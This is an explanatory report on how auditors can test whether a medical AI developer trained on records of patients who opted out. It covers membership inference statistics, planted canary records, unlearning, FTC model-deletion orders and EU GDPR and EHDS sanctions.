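If a developer's logs are missing or an auditor doesn't trust them, the finished model may still give evidence of which records went into it. The main tool is membership inference, which an auditor can run on the record of a patient who refused reuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) point out that detecting membership doesn't by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the training data was de-identified. But if a patient opted out, including her record in the training data is itself a breach, even if the model reveals nothing else about her.

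Two rates describe such a test. The *detection rate*, or true positive rate, is the share of training records that the test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold lowers both. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, rather than average accuracy, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. The standard also suits auditors, because wrongly accusing a company of unlawful training would be serious.

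### How well the tests work on large models

The strongest tests compare the model with *reference models*, which the tester trains on similar data with and without the record in question. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them to test language models with 10 million to one billion weights. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the best score was 0.699, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten passes raised one model's score from 0.573 to 0.797, so a tumour detector trained on the same scans many times may be easier to audit than a language model.

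Of the 1,000 records that the test flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were training records, compared with about 500 for random guessing. An auditor who accused the developer of using all 1,000 would have been wrong about 287 of them. Training the model again with the data in a different order could also reverse the verdict on an individual record.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about one billion weights. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated one official 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted. The model's developer had published its own run with otherwise identical data in the same order. This gave the researchers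 a nearly identical model that had not been trained on the chosen documents, a better comparison than any real auditor would have.

Even so, among documents that appeared once, the test detected 3.8% at a false positive rate of 1% and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. A refined score, which accounts for how precisely the test can measure each document, raised these figures to 8.8% and 2.94%. Tests without a comparison model detected at most 1.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

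Repetition makes documents much easier to detect. Among scientific papers, the detection rate at 1% false positives rose from 6% for one appearance to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Later training also overwrites what came before, so documents from early in the stage had kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end.

Results for clinical language models are mixed. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) reports limited but measurable leakage in a model that answers questions about patient records. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested a model with eight billion weights that had been fine-tuned on synthetic clinical notes. Its method detected 12.42% of training records at a 1% false positive rate, more than twice as many as the next best method.

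### Testing 2,000 records from patients who opted out

Suppose 2,000 patients opted out before the Lyon company received its permit, and they want to know whether it used their scans anyway. The auditor's test has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 2%, which is near the upper end of the OLMo results.

If the company used none of the scans, the auditor should expect two flags, since 0.1% of 2,000 is two. If it used all of them, the auditor should expect about 40. If it used a tenth, the auditor should expect about six, with about four from the 200 scans in training and about two from the other 1,800. Before looking at the results, the auditor decides to raise the alarm at six flags or more. A company that used none of the scans would then face a false alarm about 1.7% of the time.

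| Scans the company used | Expected flags | Chance of six or more flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 3% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 200 | 5.8 | 52% |
| 450 | 10.6 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 40 | Almost 100% |

A test's *detection limit* is the smallest amount of misuse it would reliably find. If "reliably" means a 95% chance, the limit here is about 450 scans, more than a fifth of the total. The test would miss a company that used 100 scans four times out of five. Two flags is the average for an innocent company, but it would also not be a very surprising result for a company that had used about 225 of the scans. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to document a test's detection limit, bias and uncertainty whenever they use it as evidence.

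At the basic OLMo test's detection rate of 0.19%, the auditor would flag reuse only about 18% of the time, even if the company had used all 2,000 scans.

The flags are also weak evidence about any one patient. If the company used a tenth of the scans, about two in three of the flagged scans would have been in training, but if it used 1%, only about one in six would. The auditor doesn't know which case applies, and a scan the company did use has a 98% chance of not being flagged. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for existing tests that limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged records. This protects developers, but it can leave the auditor with nothing to report. When Banaei and colleagues set such a limit at 5%, their basic test flagged no documents.

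Testing the group as a whole works much better than counting flags, which ignores every score below the threshold, even though slightly raised scores across hundreds of records are also evidence. In the OLMo experiment, comparing average scores for 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the documents had been in training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published version from before that training stage.

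If the Lyon company used a tenth of the opted-out scans, the average effect would be ten times smaller. At the strength measured for OLMo, the auditor would then need about 1,200 pairs, which 2,000 patients could supply. But each patient's scan needs a partner that resembles it and is known not to have been in training. Patients who opt out may differ from other patients in ways that affect the score, so finding suitable partners would be harder than finding enough patients.

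### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows the false positive rate, meaning how often a model trained without the woman's scan would still look as if it had been trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can know this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the scan, which requires the full dataset, the code and a great deal of computing.

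The usual shortcut is to run the test on records the company can't have used and count the false flags. This can mislead even if the count is accurate. Suppose models trained without the woman's scan happen to fit it very well in half of all training runs, but never fit the comparison scans well. The auditor would measure a false positive rate of zero, while the true rate for her scan would be 50%.

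The comparison records may also differ from hers in ways unrelated to training. Records made after the company finished training are safe to use as non-members, but they may come from newer scanners or mention newer drugs, so the model may fit them worse for that reason alone.

A model can also learn information from other documents that repeat it. Zhang and colleagues describe a model whose developer removed the Harry Potter books from the training data. The name "Harry Potter" would still be more familiar to the model than an invented one, because many websites discuss the books. In medicine, a referral letter may repeat what another hospital wrote, so a company could learn a patient's history from a document it was allowed to use.

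Similar patients can also cause false flags. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record. They describe an auditor who accuses a company before a judge and loses credibility when the company demonstrates this weakness. If the Lyon company lawfully trained on several patients with the same rare malformation, the test might wrongly flag a patient who has that malformation but opted out.

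The OLMo experiment shows how large such effects can be. Training on inserted scientific papers improved the model's predictions for unseen papers from the same source, and this improvement was larger than the additional improvement on the inserted papers themselves. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of scans from one hospital would probably fit an opted-out patient's scan from that hospital better than a scan from elsewhere, even if it had trained on neither. An auditor who took comparison scans from another hospital could therefore wrongly accuse a company of training on the patient's scan.

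These objections are strongest when an outsider tests a commercial chatbot. An access body is better placed because it has the permitted dataset and can keep the company's code. A tumour detector with 50 million weights is also small enough to train many times. Hayes and colleagues found that the benefit of extra reference models levelled off at about 128. An access body could realistically train that many small models if it did so before deleting the data.

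Zhang and colleagues also accept *extraction* as evidence. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage from a patient's notes, chance is not a plausible explanation. An auditor could have extracted plenty of such passages from the model trained on notes from American family practices, even after excluding the standard wording. But a model that copies nothing may still have been trained on the record. Hayes and colleagues estimated that, of the training records their test had identified most confidently, even the easiest to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts.

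### Markers planted at random

An auditor can know the false positive rate if the data's custodian adds randomly chosen *markers*, also called canaries, in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the publisher checks how well the model predicts that number compared with the others it could have drawn. If the developer didn't train on the article, the real number is no more likely to stand out than any other, so it has a 1% chance of ranking among the best-predicted 1%.

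An access body could use the same idea with invented patient records:

1. It writes 20 pairs of invented records. The two records in a pair are equally plausible.
2. It flips a coin for each pair, adds one record to the dataset and locks the other away.
3. It publishes a hash of the full list, so that nobody can change the list later.
4. After training, the auditor checks which record of each pair the model fits better.

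If the company didn't train on this dataset, each comparison is like a coin flip, and the model would favour the included record in at least 18 of 20 pairs about once in 5,000 trials. The auditor doesn't need reference models or assumptions about the training data, because the false positive rate follows from the coin flips.

The access body could also give each recipient different markers, so that it can trace a leaked dataset to its source. To check whether opt-outs are honoured, a hospital could register some of its invented patients as having opted out. If the model assigns unusually high probability to those records, the hospital's filter failed or the company got an unfiltered copy.

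A score of 18 out of 20 is hard to reach but plausible. In the OLMo experiment, comparison with the twin identified the right document in 85% of pairs, or 17 out of 20. Without a comparison model, the best scoring method would have been right about 57% of the time, or 11 out of 20, which is too close to chance to prove anything. An auditor without one would need around 1,000 pairs, or markers that leave a stronger trace.

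An auditor can also use markers to test a developer's claim to have used differential privacy. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the auditor includes each chosen record with 50% probability and later guesses which ones went in. At ε = 1, the auditor should guess right at most about 73% of the time, apart from luck. If 850 of 1,000 guesses are right, a claim of ε = 1 is false.

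#### Drawbacks in medical data

The markers that work best are also the least realistic. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) compares several kinds in small image models at a false positive rate of 5%. The auditor detected ordinary images only 5% to 6% of the time, no better than chance. On two datasets, it detected images with deliberately wrong labels 22% and 33% of the time, and specially designed markers 31% and 35% of the time. In a medical dataset, a wrong label means a scan with the wrong diagnosis. Twenty such scans would hardly matter among 200,000, but if they were all labelled with a disease that has only 60 real cases, they would distort what the model learns about it.

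Invented patients also create work and risk for a hospital if they are in its live records. Staff could book appointments for them or count them in official statistics. It would be safer to add them when the hospital exports the data, although copies made earlier would not contain them.

The markers also need to be secret, because a developer who can recognise them can delete them before training. But researchers who publish findings from the data have good reason to want to know that some patients are fictional. An access body could disclose the number of markers first and identify them after the audit, so that researchers can rerun their statistics without them. *SpectralCanary* (2026), which concerns hidden traces in image collections, recommends disclosure where appropriate and says the person who inserts the traces needs authority to modify the data. It also cautions that a positive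 result is statistical evidence and shouldn't stand alone as proof of unauthorised use.

Custodians can mark real records, for example by rewording them, instead of inventing patients. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), most writers accepted the reworded versions of their texts, but rewording can introduce errors. A careless change to "no known allergy to penicillin" could be dangerous in a record that doctors also use. Custodians also have to mark the text before releasing it, so this method can't help with datasets that developers already hold.

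Patients could mark their own data, but one patient contributes very little. In the experiments in *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), 100 people each marked 25 images, or 0.1% of the training set per person. Few patients have that many scans. An older detection method struggled to find the marks without falsely accusing developers, while the newer method did considerably better.

The random letters that Stibbe and colleagues added to the end of each patient's record seem the most promising option. They add no false medical facts, and the model trained with them predicted outcomes such as death in hospital almost as well as one trained without them, with an average score of 0.815 against 0.817. The model noticeably favoured the right letter for 30,529 training patients and the wrong one for 22,311. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, so it is strong evidence that the developer used the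 dataset. The letters can't show whether a particular patient's record was used, because the model strongly favoured a letter for only two patients and was wrong about one of them. A developer could also remove the letters before training.

### Removing records from a trained model

Suppose an audit shows that the Lyon company used some of the opted-out scans. Deleting them from its servers doesn't change the model's weights. *Exact unlearning* means training again without the scans, so that the new model is one the company could have produced if it had never had them. Retraining a small tumour detector is affordable, and it's the obvious remedy.

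Developers of a large model can reduce the retraining work by planning ahead. They could split 200,000 patients into 20 groups of 10,000, train a separate model on each group and combine the 20 predictions. To remove one patient, they would retrain only her group's model, which takes a twentieth of the work. However, each model learns from fewer patients and may be less accurate. If 200 patients scattered across the dataset withdraw, practically every group will contain some of them, and the saving disappears.

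*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing weights, for instance by training the model to do worse on the unwanted scans while keeping its performance on the rest. It takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but nobody can tell from the weights whether it worked. If the developer adjusts the weights too much, the model may do conspicuously badly on those scans, which also reveals that they were in the training data. The ideal check is to compare the adjusted model with one trained from scratch without the scans, but that requires the retraining the method is meant to avoid.

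So the developer has to test for removal, and the limits of membership tests apply again. If the auditor found 40 flags among the 2,000 scans before unlearning and two afterwards, unlearning clearly had an effect. But the test had only a 2% chance of flagging any one patient's scan before unlearning, so the lack of a flag afterwards is almost no evidence that the model no longer retains it. Markers would help, because if the developer unlearns the planted records in the same way as the patients' scans, the auditor can check whether the model's preference for them falls from 18 pairs to around ten.

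Brännvall and colleagues note that unlearning can also leave the patients who stay in the dataset more exposed, probably because a patient with an unusual condition stands out more when similar patients are gone. They leave open whether developers should rely on unlearning and retesting, or instead add noise during training and test the model once before release. Adding noise wouldn't satisfy a patient who wants her record out, but it would limit what the model could learn about her.

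### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also order a company to delete the whole model. In the United States, lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* describes it as making companies delete products built on data they shouldn't have used. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it several times.

In an early order, the FTC required the deletion of any algorithms or equations that came "in whole or in part" from the Facebook users' data obtained by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app company, and gave it 90 days to destroy the models it had developed with illegally collected user data. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed that it had done so. The case closest to health care concerned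 Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. In 2022 WW agreed to delete data it had collected illegally from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

The most recent deletion followed an FTC investigation, apparently without an order to delete. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained facial recognition models on them. Users didn't know, and OkCupid's privacy policy prohibited the transfer. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026. The order forbids them to misrepresent how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the settlement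 included no fine and that the FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. On 7 April, twelve years after the transfer, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and the models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) notes that some Democrats thought the settlement too weak.

The FTC may order fewer deletions in future. On the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the remedy could fall out of use. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders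 Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). That case was about poor security, so it is little guide to how the FTC will treat models.

Deleting a model is a blunt remedy if the company could retrain it without the disputed records. It makes more sense when most of the training data was unlawful, as in the Everalbum case, or when the company can't say which records it used. The threat of deletion in the latter case also gives developers a reason to document their training data.

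### Unlawful training in EU law

Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, the GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, even one trained unlawfully, but it does apply to any new patients' scans that a hospital runs through the model. If the model still contains personal data and its developer uses it, the data protection authority decides case by case whether training and use are separate purposes, and whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If another organisation uses the model, it has to check how the developer trained it. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool should find out whether an authority or a court has already found a violation, and look more closely when the risks to patients are greater.

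Authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

The European opinion's rule for anonymous models lets a developer that broke the law keep its product if it can show that the model reveals nothing about individuals. A patient who refused reuse may see the developer fined while hospitals go on using a model trained on her scan. The FTC's orders covered models developed even partly with the unlawful data, whether or not anyone could extract that data from them. The American remedy takes away what the company gained from the violation, while the European opinion focuses on the remaining risk to the people in the data. For patients who object to the use itself, the American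 remedy comes closer to what they want, when the FTC chooses to apply it.

#### EHDS sanctions

The EHDS adds sanctions for companies that break the terms of their permits. An access body that finds a violation must notify the company and give it up to four weeks to respond. It can then revoke the permit, stop the processing, and exclude the company from all EHDS data for up to five years, or start proceedings to exclude it under national law. It must also inform the access bodies in other countries, so the company can't easily apply elsewhere unnoticed.

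The regulation, according to the text published by the European Union, sets two levels of fine:

- Up to €10 million, or 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for using data outside the terms of the permit, failing to report a significant finding about a patient's health or refusing to cooperate with the access body.
- Up to €20 million, or 4% of turnover if that is higher, for a prohibited use such as marketing, taking personal data out of the secure environment, trying to identify patients or ignoring an enforcement measure.

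If the Lyon company has an annual turnover of €300 million, its maximum fine would be €20 million, because that is more than 4% of its turnover (€12 million). The size of a fine depends partly on whether the company reported the violation itself. Fines don't apply to the duty to publish results, so an access body would have to use its other powers against a company that never publishes.

Data protection authorities, not access bodies, enforce the right to opt out, and they can impose GDPR-level fines. The regulation doesn't expressly let access bodies order the deletion of a trained model, but they can take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to make processing comply, which might include deleting a model that is still in the secure environment. If the model has already left that environment, the data protection authority looks like the better route, at least if the weights contain personal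 data.

Nobody has used any of these sanctions yet, because the reuse rules don't start until March 2029. The European Commission has until March 2032 to publish guidelines on enforcement, so access bodies may spend their first three years deciding for themselves how severe to be.

### Once the weights are public

These remedies all work best while the developer still controls the model. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and retraining changes only the developer's own version. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the old weights, and websites that host them may remove them on request, but neither step deletes private copies. Removal can take a lot of work even when the files are on a single well-run site, as UK Biobank's repeated legal notices to GitHub show.

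The law may still apply to people who hold copies. If the weights contain personal data, CNIL expects everyone in the chain, including distributors and organisations that use the model, to meet their GDPR obligations. An authority could therefore tell a European hospital to stop using a published model, but would have much less influence over an anonymous user abroad.

The developer can help by publishing a corrected version and explaining what was wrong with the old one, since most hospitals would rather switch than keep a model with a known defect. If an attacker could extract diagnoses, the developer or the hospital that supplied the data should also warn the patients, although a warning also reveals to potential attackers that the old weights are worth attacking.

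Brännvall and colleagues therefore conclude that developers have to apply every protection before release. They suggest testing with a stronger attacker than the developer expects, because attacks improve and published weights don't change. Sharing a model with a known partner under contract raises the same problem, since the partner may later obtain additional information, for instance through a data breach. A company that expects disputes over opt-outs has a practical reason to offer its model only as a query service, which lets it replace the model if an audit finds against the company.
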